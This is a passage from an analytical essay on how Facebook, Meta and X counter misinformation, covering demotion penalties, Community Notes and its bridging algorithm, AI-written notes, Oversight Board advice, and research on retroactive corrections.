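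The programme did not seem to shrink the accounts' audiences for long. Total engagement with the groups showed no trend during 2021. Engagement with the websites fell from mid-2020, but it fell similarly on Twitter, which had no partnership with fact-checkers. A group penalised for 90 days can presumably recover afterwards, and an administrator can lift a strike sooner by deleting the offending post.

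The penalised groups did not change what they posted either. The median number of posts fell from 14.4 a day to 11.9, which could be due to chance, and about 10% of their links led to low-credibility sites both before and after Facebook's message. This contrasts with the AFP finding that users shared less misinformation after a fact-check. One reason may be that Facebook sent the message to administrators, while much of what appears in a group comes from members who never received it. Administrators who complain in public about a penalty are also unlikely to be persuaded by it.

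Some people who spread falsehoods may adapt by moving them to accounts that the penalties don't reach. Until soon after the 2020 election, Facebook penalised Pages that repeatedly posted misinformation but not individual users. Lazer and González-Bailón (2025) studied Facebook's data from 2020 and report in *Mark Zuckerberg's Immoderate Proposal* that most information spread through Pages, but misinformation passed largely from friend to friend, with fewer than 1% of users behind most of it. They attribute this to the gap in the penalties. If they are right, the threat of demotion discouraged Pages from spreading falsehoods, which a policy that nobody knew about could not have done, but it also showed people who wanted to keep spreading them that they could use individual accounts instead.

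They also argue that penalising repeat offenders is more reliable than judging single posts. If one rating in five were wrong and the mistakes were independent, an account's two strikes would both be mistaken only 4% of the time.

### The setting that turned demotion off

In 2023 Meta let users opt out of having fact-checked posts demoted in their feeds. Carter (2023), in *Meta is allowing users to opt out of part of its fact-checking*, describes a setting that still demoted these posts by default but offered a "don't reduce" option. People who chose it saw the posts undemoted, with the warning label.

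This setting is the opposite of silent demotion because users can find it, learn from it that demotion exists, and opt out. It largely answers the complaint that platforms override what viewers want without telling them. But Carter, writing for the campaign group Media Matters, saw it as a retreat from fighting misinformation before the 2024 election.

Carter's worry has some merit, because the people most likely to choose "don't reduce" are those who distrust fact-checkers, and labels work least well on them. If 100 such people would see a false post after its rating, and 30 of them would believe it without a label, a label that cuts their belief by Martel and Rand's 12.9% would lower that number to about 26. If Facebook also demoted the post, and demotion removed 80% of the views, about five would believe it. The gap would be narrower in practice, since many of these people would already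 have believed the claim.

Meta does not appear to have published how many people used the setting. Even a small number could matter if they saw many false posts. If the 5% of users who received 30% of the exposure all switched demotion off, an 80% cut in views would shrink to 56% across the platform.

Meta could also have used the setting to measure how much of the programme's effect comes from demotion. It could have changed the default for a random sample of users, left the notices in place for everyone, and compared how often the sample and other users shared the posts. The sample would need to be random because people who chose "don't reduce" would already have differed from those who kept the default. In 2025 Meta decided to stop demoting most fact-checked content for people in the United States, which left the setting there with little to turn off.

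## Community Notes on X and Meta: labels without demotion

The "don't reduce" setting gave some Facebook users labels without demotion. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would do the same for everyone in the United States by replacing professional fact-checkers with Community Notes, short explanations that volunteers write and other volunteers rate. X had been developing such notes since 2021. Unlike silent demotion, a note explains what is wrong with a post and leaves the post in view.

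### What a note changes

According to Meta's rules page, *Community Notes*, a note brings no penalties and doesn't affect who can see a post or how widely people can share it. The note appears at the bottom of the post and of any reshares. It can have up to 500 characters and must link to a source. Authors can ask other contributors to review a note but cannot remove it. Meta also alerts some people who had already reposted or commented on the post, and X has promised similar messages, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*.

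X's rules are less explicit. According to its help page, a post with a note "will not be labeled, removed, or addressed by X" unless it breaks the rules. That seems to exclude deliberate demotion, though the page does not mention ranking. In October 2023, X's owner, Elon Musk, announced that authors would earn no advertising revenue from noted posts, but this penalty does not hide the posts.

A note could still lower a post's ranking on X indirectly. If people who read the note stop liking and reposting the post, its predicted engagement should fall, which would lower its score. The best field study, *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025), suggests that any such effect is mild. It estimates that views fall by about 14% after a note appears, far less than the 80% that Facebook claimed for demotion. Fewer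 reposts could explain that fall without any change in ranking.

### How the algorithm chooses notes

A proposed note stays hidden until an algorithm finds that contributors who usually disagree with each other consider it helpful. Meta built its version on code that X has published. As *Community Notes by X* explains, a contributor can rate a note "not helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "helpful", which count as 0, 0.5 and 1. The ratings go into a large table with a row for each contributor and a column for each note. Most cells are empty, because people rate only a small fraction of the notes. The algorithm then searches for the numbers that best reproduce the filled cells with this formula:

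predicted rating = m + a + h + vw

Here m is a starting level for all ratings, a is how generously the contributor usually rates, and h is how helpful the note is. The contributor's viewpoint is v, and w measures how strongly the note appeals to that viewpoint. The algorithm infers each v from past ratings, without data on who is on the left or the right, by placing contributors who tend to rate alike close together. The division it finds need not be political. An expert consulted for the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (Meta funds the Board to review its moderation decisions) suggested that contributors in some country might divide over a football star.

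The search also penalises large numbers, with a penalty about five times as heavy for h as for v or w. It therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint where possible, so h, the note's helpfulness, reflects only support that viewpoint cannot explain. Under X's published settings, a note appears if h exceeds 0.4.

Suppose m is 0.2, all contributors are equally generous (so a is 0), and they form two opposed groups, A with v = 1 and B with v = −1. If everyone in A rates a note 1 and everyone in B rates it 0, the formula fits when 0.2 + h + w = 1 and 0.2 + h − w = 0. This gives h = 0.3 and w = 0.5, so the note stays hidden.

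| Ratings | Average rating | h | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 people in A all give 1, 10 in B all give 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 | No |
| 50 people in A average 0.8, 50 in B average 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.55 | Yes |
| 100 people in A all give 1, nobody in B rates it | 1.00 | 0.13 | No |

The first two rows leave out the penalties, which would lower h a little. In the third row, any h and w that add up to 0.8 would fit the ratings, so the split depends on the penalties, which make the viewpoint part five times as large as the helpfulness part.

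That third note may be accurate, but it still needs a rating from somebody in group B, however many people in group A have rated it. The first note already has ratings from both groups, and more of them will not help it. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* describes a further filter that X uses for such cases, which blocks notes whose early ratings split sharply by viewpoint, even when most are favourable.

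The rule stops the larger side from attaching notes to anything it dislikes, which it could do if a simple majority were enough. But the rule also makes notes least likely to appear on the most divisive claims, and false claims about elections are usually among them.

### Late notes and missing notes

Only 8.3% of the notes proposed on X between January 2021 and January 2025 appeared, according to a study cited by the Oversight Board. Most of the rest were still waiting for ratings. Meta reported a similar rate of about 6% in September 2025. Many of the notes that didn't appear were presumably poor or unnecessary. However, the Board also cites a study of misleading posts on X for which someone had proposed an accurate note. The note never appeared on 74% of those posts.

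Estimates of the delay between a misleading post and its note vary widely. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, found a median of more than 15 hours. The Board cites averages of 26 hours and 65.7 hours from two other studies. Fortune (2025) reports an average of 14 days, down from over 100 days in 2022. The studies cover different periods. A few notes that take weeks can also raise an average sharply, so the median is a better guide to the typical delay. Because the feed favours new posts, even 15 hours is a long delay.

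Crises make the problem worse. During two American hurricanes in 2024, only 10% of the popular false claims that ISD sampled received a visible note, and those notes took 46 hours on average to appear. During the UK riots that summer, five prominent accounts that had spread false information published 1,060 posts, only one of which received a note.

Raters can also prevent agreement more easily than they can reach it. The Board cites research on X's system which found that 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes by acting strategically. On Meta, a published note can disappear during its first two weeks if new ratings go against it.

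### Notes written by AI

In late 2025, X began to let AI accounts write notes, which human contributors still have to rate. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, found that X showed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones from September 2025 to March 2026. On political subjects the rates were 15.8% and 5.7%, so the AI accounts seem better at writing notes that both sides accept.

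AI notes have probably improved coverage. Human contributors wrote about as many notes as before, and AI added 5,673 visible notes to the 35,118 visible human ones, an increase of 16%. The gain in posts covered would be smaller if some of the posts with AI notes would have received a human note anyway.

The evidence on speed is less encouraging. The median wait for a verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes, a difference that could be due to chance. The institute measured from when each note was submitted, so this comparison would miss any time that AI accounts saved by spotting false posts sooner. Even a note written in seconds needs ratings from people in both groups, and about 7,000 AI notes were still waiting for more ratings when the study ended.

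AI accounts also correct posts that need no correction, such as jokes. Raters gave this as a reason in half of their unfavourable ratings of AI notes, and every unnecessary note uses up raters' time. Still, X now depends on these accounts. Eight of them wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator figures quoted in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026). That share alone does not show that coverage kept growing, because it would also rise if people wrote fewer notes. Meta told the Oversight Board that it does not plan to let AI accounts submit notes, though contributors may use AI to draft them.

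### How much a note slows a post

Slaughter and colleagues followed about 40,000 posts on X for which contributors had proposed notes. Only some of the notes became visible. For each post with a visible note, they built a "synthetic control", a combination of posts without visible notes, weighted so that their combined engagement matched that of the noted post until the note appeared. They estimated the note's effect as the difference in engagement afterwards.

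| Measure | Fall after the note | Fall over the post's whole life | Implied share before the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46% | About 11.5% | 75% |
| Likes | 44% | 13% | 70% |
| Views | 14% | About 5.6% | 60% |

The last column follows from the other two. If a note cuts later reposts by a share r, and a share s of the reposts came before it, the total falls by r(1 − s). With r = 0.46 and a total fall of 0.115, s must be 0.75. These shares are rough because individual posts differ greatly from the average, but a strong effect on readers has only a weak effect on spread when most reposts come before the note. The same r would cut the total by 23% if half of the reposts were still to come when the note appeared, and by less than 5% if only a tenth were. Slaughter and colleagues also found that faster notes prevented more of a post's spread.

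They also found that notes shortened a post's chains of reposts but did not make its spread narrower. This makes sense if a note mainly discourages people who see the post late, through someone else's repost.

The estimates could be somewhat too high because matching posts by past engagement cannot make them alike in every way. For example, contributors may agree on a note just as news outlets debunk the claim, and some users would then have stopped sharing the post even without the note.

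*Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found no significant effect. It compared engagement with misleading posts before and after X made notes visible, first in the United States in October 2022 and then worldwide that December. The study suggests that notes came too late to affect the early stage, when posts spread fastest. This result conflicts less with the 46% than it seems to, because posts differ so much in popularity that a fall of 11.5% in lifetime reposts is hard to detect, and because notes took longer to appear in 2022.

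### Whether readers believe the note

None of these studies measured belief, so they do not show that notes change minds. The only direct evidence seems to be an internal analysis by X, cited by Slaughter and colleagues, in which people who saw a note were 20% to 40% less likely to agree with the post than people who saw the post alone. That is plausible, since fact-checkers' labels had a similar effect in surveys. But X was assessing its own programme while notes were still in their pilot, and the finding does not show whether the effect lasted.

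A note may well do more than a one-word label, because it can give an alternative explanation and comes with a source. Meta's design reduces this advantage. Mündges objects that the text appears in a smaller font, partly hidden behind a "more" link, and that readers must click further to reach the source. Some readers will see that a note exists without learning what it corrects.

### The end of US fact-checking

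Meta announced the change on 7 January 2025 without first consulting its Oversight Board, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant'*. It ended the fact-checking programme in the US once notes were available there.

Meta defends the change partly on grounds of fairness. It argues that it should not be the arbiter of truth, and that contributors who must agree despite their differences represent more points of view than a few fact-checking organisations. It also objects to the "punitive consequences" of a fact-checker's verdict, which could reduce an author's reach and income. Contributors can also write notes on opinions and politicians' posts, which Meta's fact-checkers could not rate.

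Some evidence supports Meta. The Oversight Board mentions research in which people trusted notes more than fact-checkers' flags, and other research in which the combined judgements of ordinary people came close to those of professionals. But it also mentions studies that found crowds less accurate than professionals. Another study it mentions found that fact-checking organisations were the third most common source in notes worldwide, so contributors will have less to cite if Meta's cuts put fact-checkers out of business.

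By September 2026, Meta counted 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 published notes, and said that over 200 million people in the United States had seen a note in July. The July figure includes anyone who saw at least one note that month. Someone who views 250 posts a day, the average for Facebook users in 2020, sees more than 7,000 in a month.

Meta also told Indicator that it now labels twice as many posts a day as the American fact-checking programme did. This is hard to reconcile with how that programme worked, because software copied each verdict to matching posts. Mündges points out that Meta attached fact-check labels to 49.34 million pieces of content in the EU in 2025, or about 135,000 a day. In the United States it publishes about 240 notes a day. Perhaps Meta counted each fact-check once and left out the copies. Mündges says every copy of a post needs its own note, but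 Meta's current rules allow a note to spread to near-identical posts in the same app if enough contributors agree. Even if each of the 240 notes reached ten copies, Meta would label 2,400 posts a day.

Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, provides the most useful test of coverage. He searched for notes on posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025, and found them on 3.0% of the Instagram posts and 20.5% of the X posts. Meta replied that its programme is newer than X's and needs time. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York. AFP's choices are not a random sample of false posts, and contributors may be correcting others that it never examined. Still, AFP had published a refutation of every post in this sample, so contributors had a source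 to cite.

### The 2026 midterms

The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first nationwide vote since the change. For *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes that appeared on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the month before the vote. He used a language model to sort them by subject and agreed with it on 90% of the notes he checked by hand. About a quarter (1,669) were about American politics, or roughly 54 a day.

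Some of the notes corrected politicians, as Meta had promised. Many others offered opinions or unnecessary context rather than fact-checks, so a count of published notes overstates how many false claims they corrected.

Outsiders cannot easily check much more than this. Meta told the Oversight Board that it would publish data comparable to X's, which include the text of each note and its ratings. So far it has published only a page linking to about 40 recent notes. Mantzarlis obtained the rest from a data feed behind that page.

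### The Oversight Board and Latin America

Meta consulted the Oversight Board about expanding Community Notes outside the United States. In its March 2026 opinion, the Board did not assess how well notes had worked in the United States because Meta had given it only limited data. It advised Meta not to introduce notes in countries that are in crisis or protracted conflict, or that have a history of large disinformation networks or persistent obstacles to internet access. It also said that Meta should prove it can protect contributors' identities before introducing notes in repressive countries.

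One of the Board's worries is that the algorithm could publish a note because of shared prejudice. If two large groups disagree about most things but are both prejudiced against the same minority, both may rate a hostile note as helpful. The algorithm would count this as agreement between opposing groups and publish the note, which could put people in danger during a violent conflict.

The Oversight Board considered it appropriate that Meta's notes do not reduce a post's reach, because this restricts speech less. But it doubted that notes could be Meta's main answer to harmful misinformation, given how few appear and how late. In its *Community Notes PAO*, Meta accepted the recommendation "in part" and promised to update the Board on how it would choose countries.

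In Meta's Latin American test, contributors can sign up, but the public cannot see any notes yet. The test covers 16 countries, including Nicaragua, whose government has jailed and exiled journalists, so the Board's concern about contributors' identities applies even before notes are visible. Mündges criticises Meta for not stating what result would persuade it to keep the fact-checkers. On 10 September, the Board asked the company not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checkers, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

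The change in the United States already affects other countries. Users abroad cannot see American notes, and Mündges reports that Meta discourages fact-checkers from labelling posts by publishers outside their own country. A false post from an American publisher can therefore reach a reader in Spain without a note or a fact-check.

### When most posts get neither

The earlier worked example can be used to estimate a note's effect on belief, since its assumption that 60% of viewers see the post before any flag happens to match the share of views that came before notes on X. If a note cuts later views by 14% and cuts belief among the remaining later viewers by 30%, the number of believers falls from 300,000 to about 252,000, compared with 204,000 under silent demotion. The note would reduce the number of believers by about half as much as silent demotion would.

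Coverage then matters more than the strength of either measure. If notes appeared on 20.5% of such posts, X's rate in the AFP sample, the total number of believers would fall by 3.3%. At Instagram's rate of 3.0%, it would fall by 0.5%. Silent demotion would prevent more false beliefs than X's notes if it reached just 11% of the posts. People who see posts without notes would get no explanation and no protection from exposure, and some might take the missing note as a sign that the post is true.

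The scarcity of notes is a poor argument against labels in general. Facebook's fact-checking labels reached millions of posts because software could copy a verdict to other posts without waiting for a vote. Notes are scarce because of the rule for publishing them. A platform could relax that rule, recruit more raters or pay fact-checkers to write notes.

The platform could also demote a post while a promising note waits for ratings, then show the note to anyone who still comes across the post. This would protect some of the viewers who now see the post before the note appears. But early support often comes from one side, so the platform would be acting on a partisan judgement. Demotion could also delay the note itself, because Meta's list of notes awaiting ratings gives priority to new posts with many views, and a demoted post would move down the list. The Oversight Board noticed a similar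 problem in Meta's current system, which makes posts that probably break its rules less visible to contributors, so some of the posts that most need an explanation may be less likely to get one.

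## Corrections sent to people who have already seen a false post

By the time a platform demotes a post or attaches a note, many people have usually seen it and moved on. The platform records what it showed each user and how the user responded, so it can often identify these people and could message them to say the claim was false. *Correcting the Record* (2020), by the campaign group Avaaz, calls such messages retroactive corrections. Avaaz wants platforms to send them to everyone who has seen a viral falsehood.

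In the worked example, a correction that reached half of the early viewers did almost four times as much good as a label on a demoted post. But the example assumed that the correction worked as well as a label and that everyone who received it read it.

### Porter and Wood's imitation of Facebook

Avaaz commissioned Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood, two academics who study corrections, to test the idea. They used a website that Avaaz had built to resemble Facebook. The survey company YouGov recruited a representative sample of 2,000 Americans, each of whom scrolled through two short feeds.

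The first feed mixed three ordinary posts, such as travel pictures, with up to five false ones. The second had three new ordinary posts, plus corrections for all, some or none of the false posts the person had just seen. Each person got a random selection of false posts and a random number of corrections. So for any one claim, some participants saw neither the post nor the correction, some saw only the post, and some saw both. Participants could skip anything in either feed.

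The false posts had all circulated on the real Facebook. One implied that workers need hazmat suits to install 5G towers, and another included a made-up quotation in which Donald Trump insulted Republican voters. At the end, participants rated each claim as true, probably true, probably false or false, or said they were not sure.

On average, 49.4% fewer people believed a claim if they had seen the correction as well as the post. The reduction ranged from 42% for the 5G claim to 61.5% for the Trump quotation, and was similar for Republicans (50%) and Democrats (47%). These figures are relative, so a halving could mean a fall from 60% to 30% or from 10% to 5%. Someone who moved from "probably true" to "not sure" presumably counted as no longer believing the claim.

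*Political Misinformation and Factual Corrections on the Facebook News Feed* (2022), a later journal article by Porter and Wood, reports two experiments in which corrections improved accuracy by 0.62 points on a five-point scale. According to George Washington University's *Corrections On Facebook News Feed Reduces Misinformation* (2022), the correction in the first experiment appeared above a copy of the false post, and in the second the researchers blurred the copy. The first experiment is probably the commissioned study, since it used several of the same false stories. If so, the 0.62 comes partly from the same data as the 49.4% and does not independently confirm it.

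Avaaz also funded the research in the article. It was campaigning for this policy and had spent months refining the design of the corrections. Porter and Wood say they were free to report whatever they found, and random assignment makes it hard for a sponsor to produce an effect this large. A sponsor could more easily influence the choice of claims, and five memes with clear refutations are easier to correct than a misleading story built from true facts.

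### Why the correction did more than the post

Seeing a false post without a correction lowered accuracy by only 0.13 points, about a fifth of what the correction added. People who saw both the post and the correction were therefore roughly half a point more accurate than people who saw neither. Much of the false belief that the corrections removed cannot have come from the posts. Participants must have held it before the experiment or found the claim plausible when surveyed.

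Perfect demotion would have spared these participants the 0.13-point loss but left the rest of their false belief in place. The correction dealt with both, which is a reason not to rely on demotion alone.

However, the experiment favoured corrections in several ways. Participants saw them moments after the false posts, in a feed of no more than eight items. A Facebook user in 2020 saw about 250 posts a day, and Avaaz estimates that fact-checkers take between two days and two weeks to correct a post after someone flags it. The imitation feed also had no posts from real friends, which George Washington University lists as a limitation. People may be slower to accept that a claim is false if their sister posted it than if an invented stranger did.

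Porter and Wood's results don't show how long the improvement lasts. Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, running eight experiments in the last two months of the 2020 US election campaign and following participants over time. Fact-checks still made people's beliefs more accurate later on, though the effect faded. The fact-checks barely changed attitudes.

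The experiment may have understated how well corrections would work in real use. When Avaaz tested its designs beforehand, over half of the testers did not believe the corrections, because they had never heard of Facebook issuing any. Avaaz expects people to trust corrections more once a platform introduces them officially. That seems plausible, although an unexpected message telling people they have been misled can look like a scam.

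### What platforms have sent

Facebook was able to send corrections to people who had seen a false post before it adopted the policy. Avaaz cites a Bloomberg report that Facebook's staff wrote messages debunking hoaxes about the company and showed them to users who had shared those hoaxes.

In April 2020 Facebook announced alerts about Covid-19 falsehoods. VentureBeat, a technology news site, quotes Guy Rosen, the executive in charge, promising messages to people who had "liked, reacted, or commented on" harmful misinformation that the company had since removed. VentureBeat's own summary also includes anyone who had the content in their feed. Rosen's wording is probably more accurate, since it came from the company.

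The alerts linked to a World Health Organization list of debunked myths without identifying the false post, so a person who had liked a post about curing the virus with garlic water had to work out which myth was relevant. Porter and Wood's corrections contradicted a particular claim, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of an alert this vague. Christoph Schott, a campaign director at Avaaz, welcomed the alerts but hoped that Facebook would make them more precise.

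Rosen's promise also covered only posts that Facebook had deleted, so people who had seen a post that Facebook demoted or labelled would get no correction. Of the 100 false Covid-19 posts that Avaaz examined in a separate report, 41% were still on the platform even though fact-checkers had flagged them.

X's alerts are more specific, because each is about a single post that has received a Community Note. Social Media Today reported in 2023 that X had expanded them to cover even its most widely seen posts. According to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts that receive* (2026), X alerts people who liked, reposted or replied to the post only after the note has been visible for 24 hours, and alerts the post's author after six hours.

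The wait presumably avoids alerting people to a note that raters later reject, but it adds to an already long delay. ISD found a median of more than 15 hours between a post and its note, so a typical alert would arrive at least 39 hours after the post. For the hurricane rumours ISD studied, the average would be about 70 hours, and people may have acted on the claim by then.

On 8 July 2026, Elon Musk announced that X would also send direct messages to people who had interacted with a corrected post. Hutchinson (2026), in *X will DM users about Community Notes updates*, notes that X already sent notifications in this situation, so the direct messages change how noticeable the alert is. X appears to have launched the messages within a month, but the only report of the launch seems to be Akhbaar24's *"إكس" تنبّه عند التفاعل مع المنشورات المزيفة*, a Saudi news item from 1 August, which gives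 the sending account as @NoteUpdates.

Meta began testing alerts for its own Community Notes in September 2025. It had published only about 900 notes by then, so not many users can have received an alert. Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes* (2025) reports that the company had done something similar under its fact-checking programme.

| Alert | Who receives it | What it concerns |
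|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2020 | People who liked, reacted to or commented on Covid-19 falsehoods that Facebook had removed | Covid-19 myths in general |
| X | People who liked, reposted or replied to a post that later received a note | That post |
| Meta, since 2025 | Some people who reposted, commented on or requested a note for a post that later received one | That post |

Meta does not say on its rules page how many people open these alerts or whether they believe the claim less afterwards. Musk gave no such figures in his announcement either. For now, the evidence for alerts comes mainly from experiments with other kinds of correction.

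### People who only looked

All three kinds of alert were only for people who had interacted with the post, and most people who see a post don't. According to VentureBeat, the 100 Covid-19 posts Avaaz studied had 117 million views and 1.7 million shares, or one share for every 69 views. Facebook could also alert people who liked or commented on a post, but people who only saw the posts must still have far outnumbered those it could alert.

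In the worked example, 180,000 of the 600,000 early viewers believed the claim. If 2% of early viewers had engaged with the post, an alert sent only to them would go to 12,000 people. Even if 80% of those people believed the claim and all of them read the alert, a 30% cut in belief would reduce the number of believers by only 2,880. If every early viewer read an alert, the same cut would reduce it by 54,000. If the alert halved belief, as in Avaaz's study, the reductions would be 4,800 and 90,000.

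Sending corrections to people who engaged with a false post has some advantages. Someone who reposted a false claim can delete the repost, and in the AFP study, publishing a fact-check more than doubled deletions. People who pressed "like" are also more likely to have believed the post than people who scrolled past it. But in other cases, engagement is a poor sign of belief. Some people comment to dispute a claim. Meta also alerts people who had asked for a note, and most of them must already have had doubts.

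Alerting everyone who saw a post requires a record of what each person has seen. X's feed already uses such a record to avoid repeating posts, but that record does not need to go back far, because the feed favours new posts. A record for corrections would have to last much longer. VentureBeat reports that Facebook took up to 22 days to put warnings on some Covid-19 posts.

A record of which posts each person has seen would be sensitive. Friends can often see what a person has liked, but nobody else can see everything the person has viewed, and a list of the health rumours and political hoaxes they have seen could reveal a good deal about them. Hackers might steal the record, or a government might demand it. A service that promises not to track people, as DuckDuckGo does, could not keep one. A platform could reduce the danger by deleting each entry after a month and tracking only posts with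 large audiences. Avaaz suggests requiring platforms to send corrections once a post has reached 10,000 viewers.

### Alerts that people ignore, resent or misremember

A retroactive correction is harder to ignore than a label on a post the person will never see again, but many people will still ignore it. Engadget suggests that X's notifications may be easier to ignore than direct messages, which could be one reason for the change to direct messages. Direct messages also interrupt people more, and users who find them irritating may turn them off or stop opening them.

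Annoying users is a small problem while notes are scarce, but it would grow if a platform corrected every false post for everyone who had seen it. In the 2020 Meta experiment, people with their usual feeds saw posts from untrustworthy sources at least five times a day on average. Many of those posts would not have needed a correction, but a minority of users saw most of them, so those users would get the most corrections. A weekly summary might be more bearable, though it could delay a correction by up to a week.

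Another worry is that an alert will remind people of a claim they had forgotten. Someone who scrolled past a rumour on Monday may have forgotten it by Friday, when the platform tells them it is false.

Porter and Wood could not test this, because their participants had no time to forget. But people who saw the post and the correction were more accurate than people who had seen neither, so a reminder that comes with a refutation should leave a forgetful viewer better informed at first. The correction may then fade from memory faster than the claim. The second experiment blurred the original post to avoid showing the picture and headline again, and corrections still improved accuracy. The text of the correction still has to mention the claim, however. Facebook's 2020 alerts avoided repeating the particular post, but as a result they did not tell people what they had got wrong.

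A mistaken alert is also harder to undo than a mistaken label, which a platform can take off the post. The platform has to send a second alert to everyone who received the first, and some of them will read only one of the two. Stöckel, Stöckli and colleagues found in *The Power of the Crowd* that corrections from other users made false news seem less accurate, but that mistaken corrections could damage belief in true news. Meta could prevent some false alarms by waiting two weeks, until raters can no longer overturn a note, but that is a long time to leave people misinformed.

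### Election fraud and the people corrections miss

Many of Trump's supporters still believed in 2022 that fraud was widespread in the 2020 US election, even though refutations were easy to find. In *Outlet- and Topic-Level Selective Avoidance Limit the Reach of Content*, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues investigated whether believers resist corrections or rarely see them.

In January 2021, Lavigne and colleagues ran an experiment with 3,847 Americans. Half read a shortened Associated Press article debunking five of Trump's claims about fraud. Everyone then rated three false statements and three true ones on a four-point scale. The article lowered belief in the false statements by 0.20 points and raised belief in the true ones by 0.12. The researchers found no measurable difference in its effect between people who approved of Trump and people who did not.

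The effect was smaller than Porter and Wood's: a fall of 0.20 points is about 7% of the scale's range, while their 0.62 is about 16%. The experiments differed in many ways, but the lower figure is probably a better guide to what an alert could do against a claim that a president has repeated for months.

Lavigne and colleagues then examined the web browsing of 1,596 people between September 2020 and January 2021, excluding social media. They used a language model to identify articles that challenged claims of fraud with facts and evidence. Biden supporters saw 14.3 such articles on average and Trump supporters saw 3.5, although both groups read about the same amount of news. A few very heavy readers inflated this gap. The groups were closer in the share who saw at least one such article, which was 45% of Biden supporters and 36% of Trump supporters.

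Trump supporters read less about election fraud, and what they did read came more often from outlets that seldom challenged the claims. Within a given outlet, the two groups read a fairly similar mix of articles. Lavigne and colleagues conclude that the hardest part of correcting misinformation is "reaching vulnerable audiences".

A strong argument for retroactive correction is that it reaches people who did not go looking for it, whereas a fact-check on a news site reaches people who choose that site and that subject. A platform that knows who saw a false post can send a correction to exactly those people, including those who never read a newspaper that would contradict it. They can still dismiss the message, and people who avoid the subject may well do so.

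The browsing data also suggest that platforms can't send corrections to everyone who has heard a false claim. During those months, 52% of Trump supporters opened no online articles about election fraud. The study left out social media, so some of them may have seen the claims there, and a platform could have alerted them. Others must have heard about fraud from television, friends or Trump's speeches, and no platform has a list of those people.

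A correction that reaches a believer may still not change the broader belief behind the claim. Dartmouth's *The Narrow Reach of Targeted Corrections* reports that correcting specific claims did not affect broader beliefs about election integrity. A person may accept that thousands of dead people did not vote in 2020 and still think that someone stole the election in another way. Alerts tied to single posts are better suited to false reports about a flood or a medicine, where no broader belief is involved.
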